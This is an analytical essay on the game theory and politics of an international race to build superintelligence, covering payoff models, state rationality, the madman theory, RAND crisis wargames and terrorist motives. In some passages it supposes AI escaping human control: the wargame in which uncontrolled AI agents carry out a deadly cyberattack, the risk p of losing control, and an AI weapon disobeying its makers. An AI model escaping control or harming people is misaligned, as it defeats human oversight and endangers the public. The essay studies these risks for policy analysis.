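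There are reasons to be cautious about this agreement. A post on social media commits its author to almost nothing, and a leading company can gain from a slowdown that binds everyone, because it keeps its lead. Musk had lobbied against the president's executive order only four months earlier. Amodei himself wrote that progress would "still seem fast". Admitting outside evaluators is a more serious step, because they can see what a company is doing, but it does not by itself slow development.

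Still, the calls suggest that several of the people in the race would prefer a slower one or none at all. They could probably get that if only American companies were racing, because Congress can impose the same rules on all of them. But no government can impose rules on both the United States and China. Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, say that rules at home would let foreign competitors catch up. Fear of China therefore helps keep American companies racing one another, whether or not China is racing.

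### Why a rational country might race

Some writers think the race is inescapable. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an online essay by a philosophy teacher who disagrees, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a treaty would be unstable because a country could easily break out of it, and being a few months behind might mean being behind for good. Hunter Ash, a commentator on social media, adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but people worried about AI safety see building a superintelligence as the same act as using it. A country that kept its promise not to build one would have nothing to retaliate with if a rival broke its own promise.

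Both are describing a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent. Abraham and colleagues apply the idea to two identical countries, each of which must choose between a careful pace and a hasty one without seeing the other's choice. One of them will build general AI first and receive A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, their chances are even. If only one hurries, the careful country has a chance x of winning, which is less than a half. If either hurries, both pay a cost c, which covers accidents, misuse and war. Hurrying while the other is careful pays if

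(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. A country that hurries alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 80, or 24. If c is 10, both countries will hurry, which leaves their chances at 50% and makes each 10 worse off. If c is 40, a country that hurries alone loses more than it gains, so two careful countries have no reason to change. But a country that expects its rival to hurry should hurry as well, because it will lose the 40 either way.

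Katzke and Futerman call this last situation a trust dilemma. Other writers call it a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Neither side therefore gains by breaking a treaty if it trusts the other to keep it.

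Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In rounds when general AI does not arrive, the countries still earn something from the AI they have. Suppose hurrying alone brings a net gain of 14 (24 minus a cost, c, of 10) and each country sticks to one pace throughout. If general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the careful pace is stable when it earns about 1.6 more per round than hurrying alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 more. Shorter forecasts, like those of November 2026, therefore make a prisoner's dilemma harder to escape. They have the opposite effect when c is 40, because general AI is then mostly a danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study, likewise finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

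The countries in the repeated game can also threaten to hurry forever if the other side hurries once. The threat is useful only if they can tell when the other side has hurried.

### A worked example

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose two governments are deciding whether to race to superintelligence. Mutual restraint is worth 0 to each. Building the system first and keeping control of it is worth 10, being dominated by the other side is worth −50, and a catastrophe in which everyone loses control is worth −100. Whoever builds the system loses control of it with probability p.

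A government that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, so racing alone is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This is better than restraint only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If both governments race, each has an even chance of being first, so racing is worth −20 − 80p, compared with −50 − 50p for a government that stands aside while its rival races.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
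|---|---|---|
| **p = 5%: hold back** | 0 | −52.5 |
| **p = 5%: race** | 4.5 | −24 |
| **p = 20%: hold back** | 0 | −60 |
| **p = 20%: race** | −12 | −36 |

When p is 5%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both governments therefore race and get −24 each, though they would each have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 20%, racing alone is worth −12, so two governments that trust each other will both hold back. But if one expects the other to race, it will race too, because racing is then worth −36 and holding back −60. With these payoffs, a government whose rival is racing does better to race than to hold back at any p below 100%.

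*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches the same threshold with a similar model. The game becomes a trust dilemma when p is above W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the catastrophe. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash claims that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well over 50%. By this model, that would be right only for someone who thought extinction was no worse than victory was good.

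This formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, and the essay correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of losing strongly affects how much trust is needed. In the worked example with p at 20%, holding back is the better choice only while the chance that the rival races is below one in three. If being dominated were as bad as extinction, at −100, that chance would have to be below about 21%. If it were only −10, holding back would be the better choice even if the rival were slightly more likely than not to race.

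This part of the dispute is about values, and evidence will not settle it. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it, and that choice is instrumentally rational. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view, which is also instrumentally rational. When he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

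### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors would not have to be perfect, because a race would be so disastrous that both sides would accept some doubt. The payoffs in their table support this, since under them a country should hold back even if it thinks there is an 85% chance that its rival will race. But they also assume that a country that holds back alone ends up only slightly worse off than if it had raced too, which is surprising in an argument about a weapon that would put one country at another's mercy.

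In the worked example, holding back requires more confidence in the rival, especially near the threshold. At a p of 30%, a government can hold back even if the chance that its rival races is as high as 52%, but at a p of 10%, that chance must be below 4%. This may help to explain the events of September 2026. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. People with payoffs like these and an estimate close to 10% would prefer that everyone slowed down, but would need to be nearly certain that their rivals would slow down before doing so themselves. The four men may value the outcomes differently, and for a company, losing might mean bankruptcy rather than conquest.

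Providing that certainty is difficult. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control treaties are so rare. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn its other military secrets. This is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but think superintelligence would meet both because building it would require a huge and distinctive project.

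That expectation was reasonable if governments were going to build superintelligence in special facilities, but the companies now in the lead make it look doubtful. They sell AI models to the public while also pursuing superintelligence, and much of the work is the same, so an inspector could not simply look for a separate project. An agreement might instead limit the computing power used to train any single model, whatever its purpose. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms could weaken such controls by making smaller data centres sufficient.

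Governments can also try to make losing less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In the worked example, this resilience would bring the −50 closer to zero. Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals by showing that it would not threaten their survival even if it could, which would change the same number for China. They admit that such promises are hard to believe. A country's leaders and their aims can change, and a penalty large enough to restrain a government today might look trivial to one that had become all-powerful.

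Neither approach would help if p were 5%. Racing alone would still be worth 4.5, because a government that races alone has no fear of losing. The two sides could then avoid a race only by making winning less attractive, for example by agreeing in advance to share what the winner built, or by punishing whoever started the race.

### An honest mistake can start a race

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know the risks and benefits and agree about them, but real governments would have to guess. Nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligence, so there is no record from which to calculate p, and experts' estimates of it vary widely.

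Suppose that p is really 20%, but one government's advisers honestly estimate it at 5%. That government thinks racing alone is worth 4.5, so it races. The other government has the right figure and wanted peace, but it now expects −60 if it holds back and −36 if it races, so it races too. Both now face −36, when they could have had 0 if neither had raced. Both governments acted rationally, but the first had poor information.

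A government may race merely because it suspects its rival of underestimating the danger, even if the rival does not. If it believes p is 20%, it will race when it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. Public boasting about winning can therefore do harm even when there is no policy behind it. A Chinese official who reads that whoever wins AI wins has some reason to think the American president expects a prize rather than a catastrophe, even though the official has learned nothing about what the American government is building.

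Better information would prevent some of these mistakes. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share research on AI safety, and point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But in the worked example, if shared research cut p from 20% to 5%, each government would have a new reason to race alone, and two governments that had been at peace would both end up at −24. The model cannot show that this would happen, because it leaves out the trust that years of joint work might build. It still suggests that governments should agree on how to share the benefits of superintelligence before they learn how to build it safely.

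## How rational are governments and their leaders?

A government that weighs costs and benefits sensibly may still race to superintelligence, but its rivals can predict what it will do and try to change its calculation. If many governments weigh them badly, game theory is a poor guide to their behaviour, and threats and treaties become less reliable. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about how rational governments are, and their evidence comes mostly from decisions to go to war.

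### The case that states are usually rational

In *How States Think* (2023), the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that most states are rational most of the time. They consider a state's goals rational if it puts its survival first, and its strategy rational if its leaders rely on a credible theory of world politics and choose a policy through real deliberation. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, consistent logic and supporting evidence. Deliberation can end in agreement, or with a leader choosing between the two sides of an open debate. It fails if people silence each other, lie or withhold information.

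Mearsheimer and Rosato judge a state's rationality by how it made a decision, regardless of the outcome. They can therefore call Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor rational, although it led to Japan's ruin. Japan's leaders knew that the United States was much stronger, but an American embargo was draining their oil reserves, and they thought their chances would only get worse if they waited.

In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato examine ten decisions that many people have called irrational and find all ten rational, according to Gluck's review, *What Makes a State Rational?* (2023). They judge only four decisions irrational: Germany's attempt before the First World War to deter Britain by building a large battle fleet, Britain's reluctance in the 1930s to prepare an army to fight on the Continent, the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, and the invasion of Iraq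 in 2003. The New York Journal of Books' review points out that the book rates Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as more rational than the American invasion of Iraq.

Gluck complains that the case studies are too short to show that anyone deliberated. Mearsheimer and Rosato report that French leaders agreed to resist Germany after the Munich crisis of 1938, but don't say how they reached agreement, so the prime minister may simply have bullied his opponents. They report that President Johnson met his advisers before escalating the war in Vietnam, but say almost nothing about what they discussed. Their evidence that Russia's leaders deliberated before invading Ukraine is the word of Russia's foreign minister and an old CIA memorandum about Russian fears of NATO.

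These are serious gaps. Finding ten of fourteen cases rational also doesn't show how often states are rational, because Mearsheimer and Rosato chose the cases. And their test is easy to pass, since a state can deliberate carefully about a credible theory that is false. They count as credible both realism, which holds that states compete for power to survive, and liberalism, which holds that states can gain by cooperating. A government could therefore race to superintelligence on realist grounds, or sign a treaty against it on liberal ones, and be rational either way. Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right about most states, their conclusion does little to help predict which a government would choose.

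### How rational states end up at war

James Fearon, who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, became known for an earlier argument about why wars happen. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Two states would both do better to agree beforehand on whatever the war would have decided and avoid the losses of fighting.

In his example, two states have $100 to divide. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each of them, and both should prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. In general, suppose state A would win with probability p, and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B, as shares of what they are fighting over. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between

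p − c_A and p + c_B

Since war always causes losses, this range of deals always exists. Fearon thinks there are two good explanations for why rational leaders would still fail to agree on one.

One reason rational states can end up at war is that each side has secrets and a reason to lie about them. If both states in the example are sure they will win, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy them both. They cannot easily clear up the mistake by talking, because a weak state would also claim to be strong.

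The other answer is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a deal. Powell (2006) shows that this can make bargaining break down when power shifts far and fast, as it might with general AI. Suppose the two states will divide $100 every year for five years, and that a war now would settle all five years at once. War is worth 0.5 × 500 − 20, or $230, to each, so an even split, worth $250, is better for both. Now suppose that one state will have general AI after the first year and will then be able to take everything. The most it can offer its rival is the first year's $100, because nobody could make it keep a promise to share the rest. The rival does better to attack at once, since war is worth $230 to it. If general AI were four years away, there would be time to pay the rival enough to keep the peace. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both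 of Fearon's mechanisms, and especially this one, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI.

Fearon shows that rational states can go to war, but not that most wars began this way. He leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while their soldiers and citizens suffer for it, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. He also assumes that leaders do not like gambling with their own survival, and suggests Hitler as a possible exception.

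His standard of rationality is much stricter than Mearsheimer and Rosato's. By his standard, two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds, so if they disagree because the problem is complicated, at least one of them is not fully rational. AI experts who read the same papers give very different estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Hardly any government could therefore meet his standard on general AI, even if its leaders are sensible.

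### Misperception and bias

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that leaders misread each other in predictable ways. One common mistake is to see an attempt at cooperation as hostile. In a trust dilemma, this mistake can be enough to start a race.

*The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* (Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues, 2017) reviews the experiments that have since tested ideas like these. People tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they face a loss. This may explain why Egyptian president Anwar Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 despite Israel's military superiority. Israel had captured the Sinai from Egypt six years earlier, and Sadat still saw it as Egyptian land. The Israelis misjudged how much he would risk to recover it, and his attack surprised them. If the same tendency applies to AI, a country that thinks it is losing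 its lead will take more risks than one that never had a lead.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues also describe Philip Tetlock's research, which found that foreign policy experts are poor forecasters, especially those with strong ideologies. They often overestimate a threat because they can imagine how it would come about. Dick Cheney, the American vice president at the time of the Iraq war, said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty". In a trust dilemma, a leader who reasoned like this about a rival's secret AI project would always race.

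Perhaps politicians are better at such judgements than other people, since their careers depend on calculation. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested this by giving serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same tasks as ordinary citizens. One was a well-known puzzle about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the usual version, some people choose between a programme that will certainly save 200 of them and one with a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Others get the same choice described in deaths, so the safe programme means that 400 people will certainly die.

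The wording of the question strongly affected the choices of both politicians and citizens, although it should have made no difference. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. When the question was about lives saved, 41% of the politicians chose the gamble, and when it was about deaths, 80% did. The figures for citizens were 36% and 71%. The sample of politicians is too small to show that the wording affected them more than the citizens, but it clearly affected them no less.

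Sheffer and colleagues also report that politicians are more inclined than citizens to keep putting money into a failing project. They asked both groups whether to add $100 million to a $500 million government loan scheme that had lost money. Of the politicians, 84% said yes, compared with 71% of the citizens. But in the scenario, officials predicted that the new money would be repaid and would also recover all the earlier losses, so anyone who believed them had good reason to agree. The politicians were also no more willing to continue when the scheme had lost $200 million than when it had lost $50 million, although people who continue because they can't accept a loss should be more willing after a larger one. The result may show only that politicians trust official forecasts more than citizens do.

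None of these tasks was about war, and nobody suffered for a wrong answer. Hafner-Burton and colleagues acknowledge that much research in their field relies on students, who may differ from experienced leaders, and that other researchers have failed to reproduce some of psychology's best-known results. In a sceptical conclusion to the collection that their review introduces, Robert Powell stresses that the experiments study individuals, while most theories of war are about states.

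A government can be more sensible than the people in it. Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out that slow procedures and quarrels between departments bring out information that one person would miss. But this protection depends on the leader. They cite research by Elizabeth Saunders comparing the first President Bush, who had long experience of foreign policy when he fought Iraq in 1991, with his son, who had little when he invaded it in 2003. Saunders argues that inexperienced leaders depend more on their advisers and are worse at checking the advisers' work. Few leaders have any experience of general AI, so they may have the same problem with it.

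### Saddam Hussein's mistake

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a good case for comparing the two schools, because Saddam Hussein lost everything by it. Iraq had got rid of its banned weapons in the 1990s, but Saddam never convinced the Americans of this. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had kept the world guessing because he feared Iran more than the United States. Fearon's theory can account for that, since Saddam had good reason to hide his weakness from a dangerous neighbour. By the time he let United Nations inspectors back in at the end of 2002, his years of concealment had made his denials hard to believe.

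Saddam's wish to bluff Iran does not explain why he took so long to see the danger of an American invasion. Hafner-Burton and colleagues say that the United States signalled its intentions repeatedly and that Saddam "remained impervious to new information". By March 2003 more than 200,000 American and British troops had gathered in the region, and he still seems to have hoped that France and Russia would prevent an invasion, or that the Americans would stop at bombing. Bluffing Iran may have been rational in the 1990s, but continuing until the bluff led to an American invasion was a gross misjudgement.

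The Americans also made serious mistakes. Members of the Bush administration believed that Iraqis would greet the troops as liberators and that democracy would then flourish by itself, so they planned badly for the occupation. Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that the Clinton administration had much the same information about Iraq but held very different beliefs. The war therefore supports the behavioural school more than it supports Fearon. It shows that a democracy with large intelligence agencies can also misjudge badly, but not that either side was indifferent to the consequences.

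### Is North Korea irrational?

Many people regard North Korea's nuclear programme as the work of a mad regime. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and its sixth in 2017, when it also tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. The programme has been very expensive and has brought some of the harshest sanctions in the world.

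North Korea's nuclear programme makes sense if its purpose is to keep the Kim family in power. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the United States invaded it. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korean officials have publicly cited both cases as reasons to keep their bombs. On this reading, keeping the bombs is worth the sanctions to the Kims, especially as the sanctions mostly hurt ordinary North Koreans.

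Those who call North Korea's regime reckless point to the risks it has run. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Later that year North Korean artillery shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. Either attack could have started a war that would probably have destroyed the regime. North Korea also helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

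American officials have disagreed about how rational North Korea's government is. In August 2017 H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser, questioned whether classical deterrence theory applied to it. Two months later Yong Suk Lee, a senior CIA official working on Korea, said publicly that Kim Jong Un was a rational actor who wanted to rule for a long time and die peacefully in his bed.

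Lee's view fits the record better. North Korea has kept its attacks small enough that South Korea and the United States could choose not to go to war over them. Once North Korea showed that its missiles could fly far enough, Kim turned to diplomacy and met Trump three times. A leader who ignored consequences would probably not stop short of war so regularly.

However, decades without a major war are weaker evidence of good judgement than they seem. If North Korea's behaviour had carried a 2% chance of war every year since 1994, the odds of reaching 2026 without one would still have been slightly better than even. A ruler who wants to survive can also take foolish risks to do so. A 2022 North Korean law requires the country's forces to launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangers their command system. This may deter anyone who hopes to win by killing Kim, but it also means a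 false alarm could start a nuclear war.

If Kim mainly wants to survive, he has as much reason to fear an AI he cannot control as he has to want a powerful one. Calling him irrational obscures his reason to fear it, which other governments could use to persuade him to be careful.

### Pretending to be mad

A leader may also gain from looking irrational, as the American strategists Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling explained early in the nuclear age. No sensible leader would start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, so nobody believes a sensible leader who threatens to, but they might believe one who seems mad. Richard Nixon called this the "madman theory" and tried it in October 1969, when he secretly put nuclear forces on alert and sent armed bombers towards the Soviet Union. He hoped this would frighten the Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam to make peace, but it had no visible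 effect.

Whether the madman theory holds depends on what kind of madness the opponent sees. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) distinguishes leaders who seem to calculate rationally in pursuit of extreme preferences from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all. If a leader is extreme about one piece of territory, an opponent can hope to satisfy him by handing it over, but nobody can be sure what would satisfy a leader who does not weigh consequences.

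McManus (2021), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, ran the first large-scale test of the theory, using news reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness, and found little support for it. Such a reputation made leaders worse at deterring challenges in general. In crises it usually did harm or made no clear difference, though according to the paper's corrected version, it may help a leader with a slight reputation for madness and a militarily rather weak country. That description might fit a small sanctioned state better than a great power.

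McManus thinks that seeming mad does harm in crises because others don't believe a madman's promises. Suppose a country would lose 30 points by giving way to a demand and 100 in a war. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that its opponent will attack if it refuses, refusing means an average loss of 20, so it refuses. If the opponent seems mad and the chance rises to 50%, the average loss from refusing rises to 50, and the country gives way. But if a madman is also 40% likely to attack after getting what he wants, giving way means an average loss of 30 + 40, or 70. That is more than the 50 from refusing, so the country refuses again.

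*Madman or Mad Genius?*, which reports five survey experiments, is a little more favourable. Seeming mad gave leaders limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but lost them significant support at home. McManus's evidence from real disputes deserves more weight, because survey respondents are not foreign ministers. Losing support at home may also matter less to a dictator than to a president.

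Even when pretending to be mad doesn't work, the madman theory gives sane leaders a reason to try it, which makes irrational leaders harder to recognise. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of leaders are irrational and behave wildly, and that 20% of the rest pretend to be irrational. Only about 21% of the leaders who behave wildly would then be irrational. If only 5% of the rest pretended, about half would be. Wild behaviour should therefore be a better sign of real irrationality if leaders have learned of McManus's results and stopped pretending, but many probably have not.

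People have argued for years about whether Donald Trump's volatility is genuine or an act. An LSE article (2017), based on an early draft of McManus's study, left the question open and added that real madness is likely to lead to strategic errors, whatever the benefits of seeming mad. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) still discussed both possibilities, after Trump had repeatedly said that peace with Iran was near and then resumed fighting. If observers cannot settle this about a politician watched as closely as Trump, they have little chance of settling it about Kim Jong Un.

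### Leaders whom nobody dares to contradict

A dictator can be capable of weighing costs and benefits and still decide badly, because the people who know the costs are afraid to mention them. Gluck quotes James Cleverly, a British minister, as saying of the invasion of Ukraine that people did not tell Putin what he needed to hear, and that Putin did not listen when they did. Many senior Russian officials did not know that an invasion was coming. If this account is right, the decision to invade fails Mearsheimer and Rosato's own test for rationality, which rules out withholding information.

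Even moderate fear can stop warnings from reaching a leader. Suppose a warning must pass through five officials, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on. The warning will reach the leader only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The same would apply to a warning that an AI weapon was disobeying its makers. In a frightened organisation, the engineers who noticed the problem would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

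Malevolent leaders, who enjoy cruelty or do not care how many people they kill, are especially likely to suffer from this. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's police shot nearly 700,000 people, including much of the army's high command. The killings may well have strengthened his hold on power, so they were not necessarily irrational. But the dead included several former heads of military intelligence. In the spring of 1941 their successor, Filipp Golikov, received many reports that Germany was about to invade, and he told Stalin that they were probably disinformation. Stalin wanted to believe him, and the invasion in June caught the army unprepared.

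By 1945, Hitler was no longer pursuing even Germany's survival, the one goal that Mearsheimer and Rosato require of a rational state. With the war lost, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and food stores, and told his armaments minister, Albert Speer, that there was no need to worry about what the German people would need to survive. No threat against Germany could have restrained him. Speer and many local officials avoided carrying out the order, so much of the destruction never happened.

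Until now every tyrant has needed thousands of people to carry out orders, and some of those people have refused. An obedient AI that could do their work would remove that check, so a malevolent leader might have more reason than most to want one. Nobody knows how many rulers are malevolent, but ruthless people probably do better in violent struggles for power, so they are likely to be more common among dictators than in the general population.

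### Officials in a simulated AI crisis

No government has yet faced a sudden crisis over general AI, so RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has simulated such crises hundreds of times, according to RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games*. In a typical exercise, ten or more people spend two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers. They hear about a crisis, discuss it and recommend a response, then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

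*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to build general AI. Players first heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build it within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had already built it and asked the government for help. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build general AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

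These players look instrumentally rational. Their recommendations followed from their beliefs and values, much as game theory would predict, and they disagreed because those differed. The wish to bypass procedures is more worrying, because the procedures are slow partly to give people time to notice mistakes. A government in a hurry loses much of its advantage over a single fallible leader. A government that believes general AI is decisive could therefore become worse at checking whether that is true.

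In a second scenario, described in a companion report also called *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players in four runs tried to work out who was responsible for a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down computer networks. The players recognised that they could not prepare to confront China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards aggressive responses.

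In the second half of the exercise, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had spent the first week preparing to fight China would have damaged its relations with the country whose help it now needed, even if each step had been reasonable given the evidence. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance for this kind of emergency.

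For a later *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. In the scenario, governments and non-state actors were racing to get similar weapons. Players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it, and whether they thought it better to restrict AI models or to focus on the people most likely to misuse them.

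The exercises are much better at revealing gaps in planning than at predicting behaviour. Girven writes in the newsletter of the RAND centre that runs them that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Only 17 of the 50 people who played the Los Angeles scenario were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same session. Most of the others were analysts from RAND and similar organisations. Smith and colleagues summarise what players discussed but do not count how many favoured each response, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs.

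Every player also took the role of an American official, so we can't tell from the exercises how advisers in Beijing or Pyongyang would behave. The players had slept, no real lives depended on what they said, and they didn't risk being shot for giving the president bad news. Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe experiments in which people who were emotionally aroused made worse strategic decisions, and a real attack on Los Angeles would be far more upsetting than a briefing about an imaginary one.

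## Would terrorists, cults or lone attackers want general AI?

Terrorist groups have much less to restrain them than governments, which have advisers, procedures and a country to lose. Terrorists kill strangers and sometimes themselves, but hardly any specialist on terrorism thinks that they are mad, and they would not necessarily use every weapon they could get. Specialists disagree about what terrorists want, and that affects whether a terrorist group would have any use for general AI.

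### Strategy or comradeship?

*The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Pape, 2003) concludes that the groups behind suicide bombing, seemingly the least rational kind of terrorism, were calculating. Pape listed every suicide attack he could find from 1980 to 2001, 188 in all. About 95% belonged to organised campaigns, and every campaign aimed at least partly to make a democracy withdraw its forces from land that the group considered its own. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, who carried out the most attacks, were a secular nationalist group with Marxist leanings. Pape accepts that many of the bombers may be fanatical, but argues that the leaders who recruit and direct them are rational.

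Pape's best evidence is the timing of the attacks. Hamas held back in early 1995 while Israel negotiated over leaving towns in the West Bank. It started bombing when its leaders came to think Israel was stalling, and stopped after Israel sped up its withdrawal. "We must calculate the benefit and cost of continued armed operations," one Hamas leader explained. Some concession followed six of the 11 campaigns that had ended by 2001, so he thinks groups kept using suicide attacks because they had learned that the attacks worked.

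*Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues, 2008) showed that Pape's list cannot reveal what makes a group choose suicide attacks, because it leaves out every other kind of attack. Of the 188 suicide attacks, 178 were about occupied land. Pape's data do not show how many of the roughly 3,967 other terrorist attacks in those years were too. If none were, then every attack over occupied land was a suicide attack (178 of 178), and almost no attacks over anything else were. If all of them were, then only 4% of attacks over occupied land were suicide attacks (178 of 4,145), compared with all ten attacks over anything else. Occupation could therefore make suicide attacks much more likely or much less likely. Pape answered that he had collected every suicide attack, but his list still lacks the other attacks needed for comparison. The objection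 weakens his evidence about timing less, and that evidence matters more for the question of rationality.

In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Abrahms (2008) doubts that terrorists mainly pursue political goals. He lists seven patterns that would be hard to explain if they did. Terrorist groups almost never get what they demand by attacking civilians. They turn to violence before trying peaceful methods, reject compromises that would give them much of what they say they want, and keep changing their demands. They often don't claim their attacks, so the victim doesn't know whose demands to meet. Unknown perpetrators carried out 64% of attacks worldwide between 1968 and the time of his study. Groups also fight rivals who share their cause, and they carry on for decades without success.

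Abrahms concludes that terrorists are rational people who mainly want close ties with their comrades. Schneier (2008), in *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*, adds that recruits usually have friends or relatives in the group already and often cannot describe its political goals. Several of the 11 September hijackers had planned to fight in Chechnya, but lacked the right paperwork and attacked America instead.

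Abrahms (2006) examined 28 well-known terrorist campaigns and found that none had achieved its stated goals by attacking civilians. Gwern's online essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* quotes a larger count, in which 4% of 648 groups won their strategic demands. But a group may rationally prefer a 4% chance to none, and these counts set a high standard for success. Abrahms asks whether the group got what it had demanded, while Pape treats a partial withdrawal as a gain.

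Both sides use the same groups as evidence. The Tamil Tigers are Pape's leading example of strategy, but in the 1980s they set out to destroy other Tamil groups, which Abrahms thinks makes little sense for people devoted to Tamil independence. *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, a reply to Abrahms, argues that he goes too far in rejecting strategic explanations. A group that hopes to rule the future Tamil state, for example, has good reason to eliminate its rivals first. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Rationales for terrorist violence* takes the middle view that groups use violence both to achieve political goals and to preserve themselves. That view fits the evidence best. Pape's evidence is mostly about the decisions of leaders, and the best of Abrahms's is about why people join, so each may be right about different people in the same group.

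Neither motive makes general AI an obvious choice. Leaders who want an army to leave their homeland need a weapon they can use a little at a time and stop using when the enemy gives way. Members who want comradeship can find it more easily in a training camp than in an AI project. Terrorist leaders are also reluctant to trust members with a lot of money, as a large AI project would require. Gwern describes how Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, criticised operatives in Yemen for buying a new fax machine when a used one would have done.

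### Most political groups need people to survive

A group that wants to govern people has no use for a weapon that might kill everyone. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland if it had annihilated humanity, and that the Islamic State wanted to control the Middle East. Even suicide bombers usually die for a community that they expect to outlive them.

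This is a strong argument that a political group would not knowingly release an AI it could not control. It applies much less to a group that wrongly thinks its AI will obey. A commander who trusted the AI could expect it to drive out the occupying army and leave everyone else unharmed.

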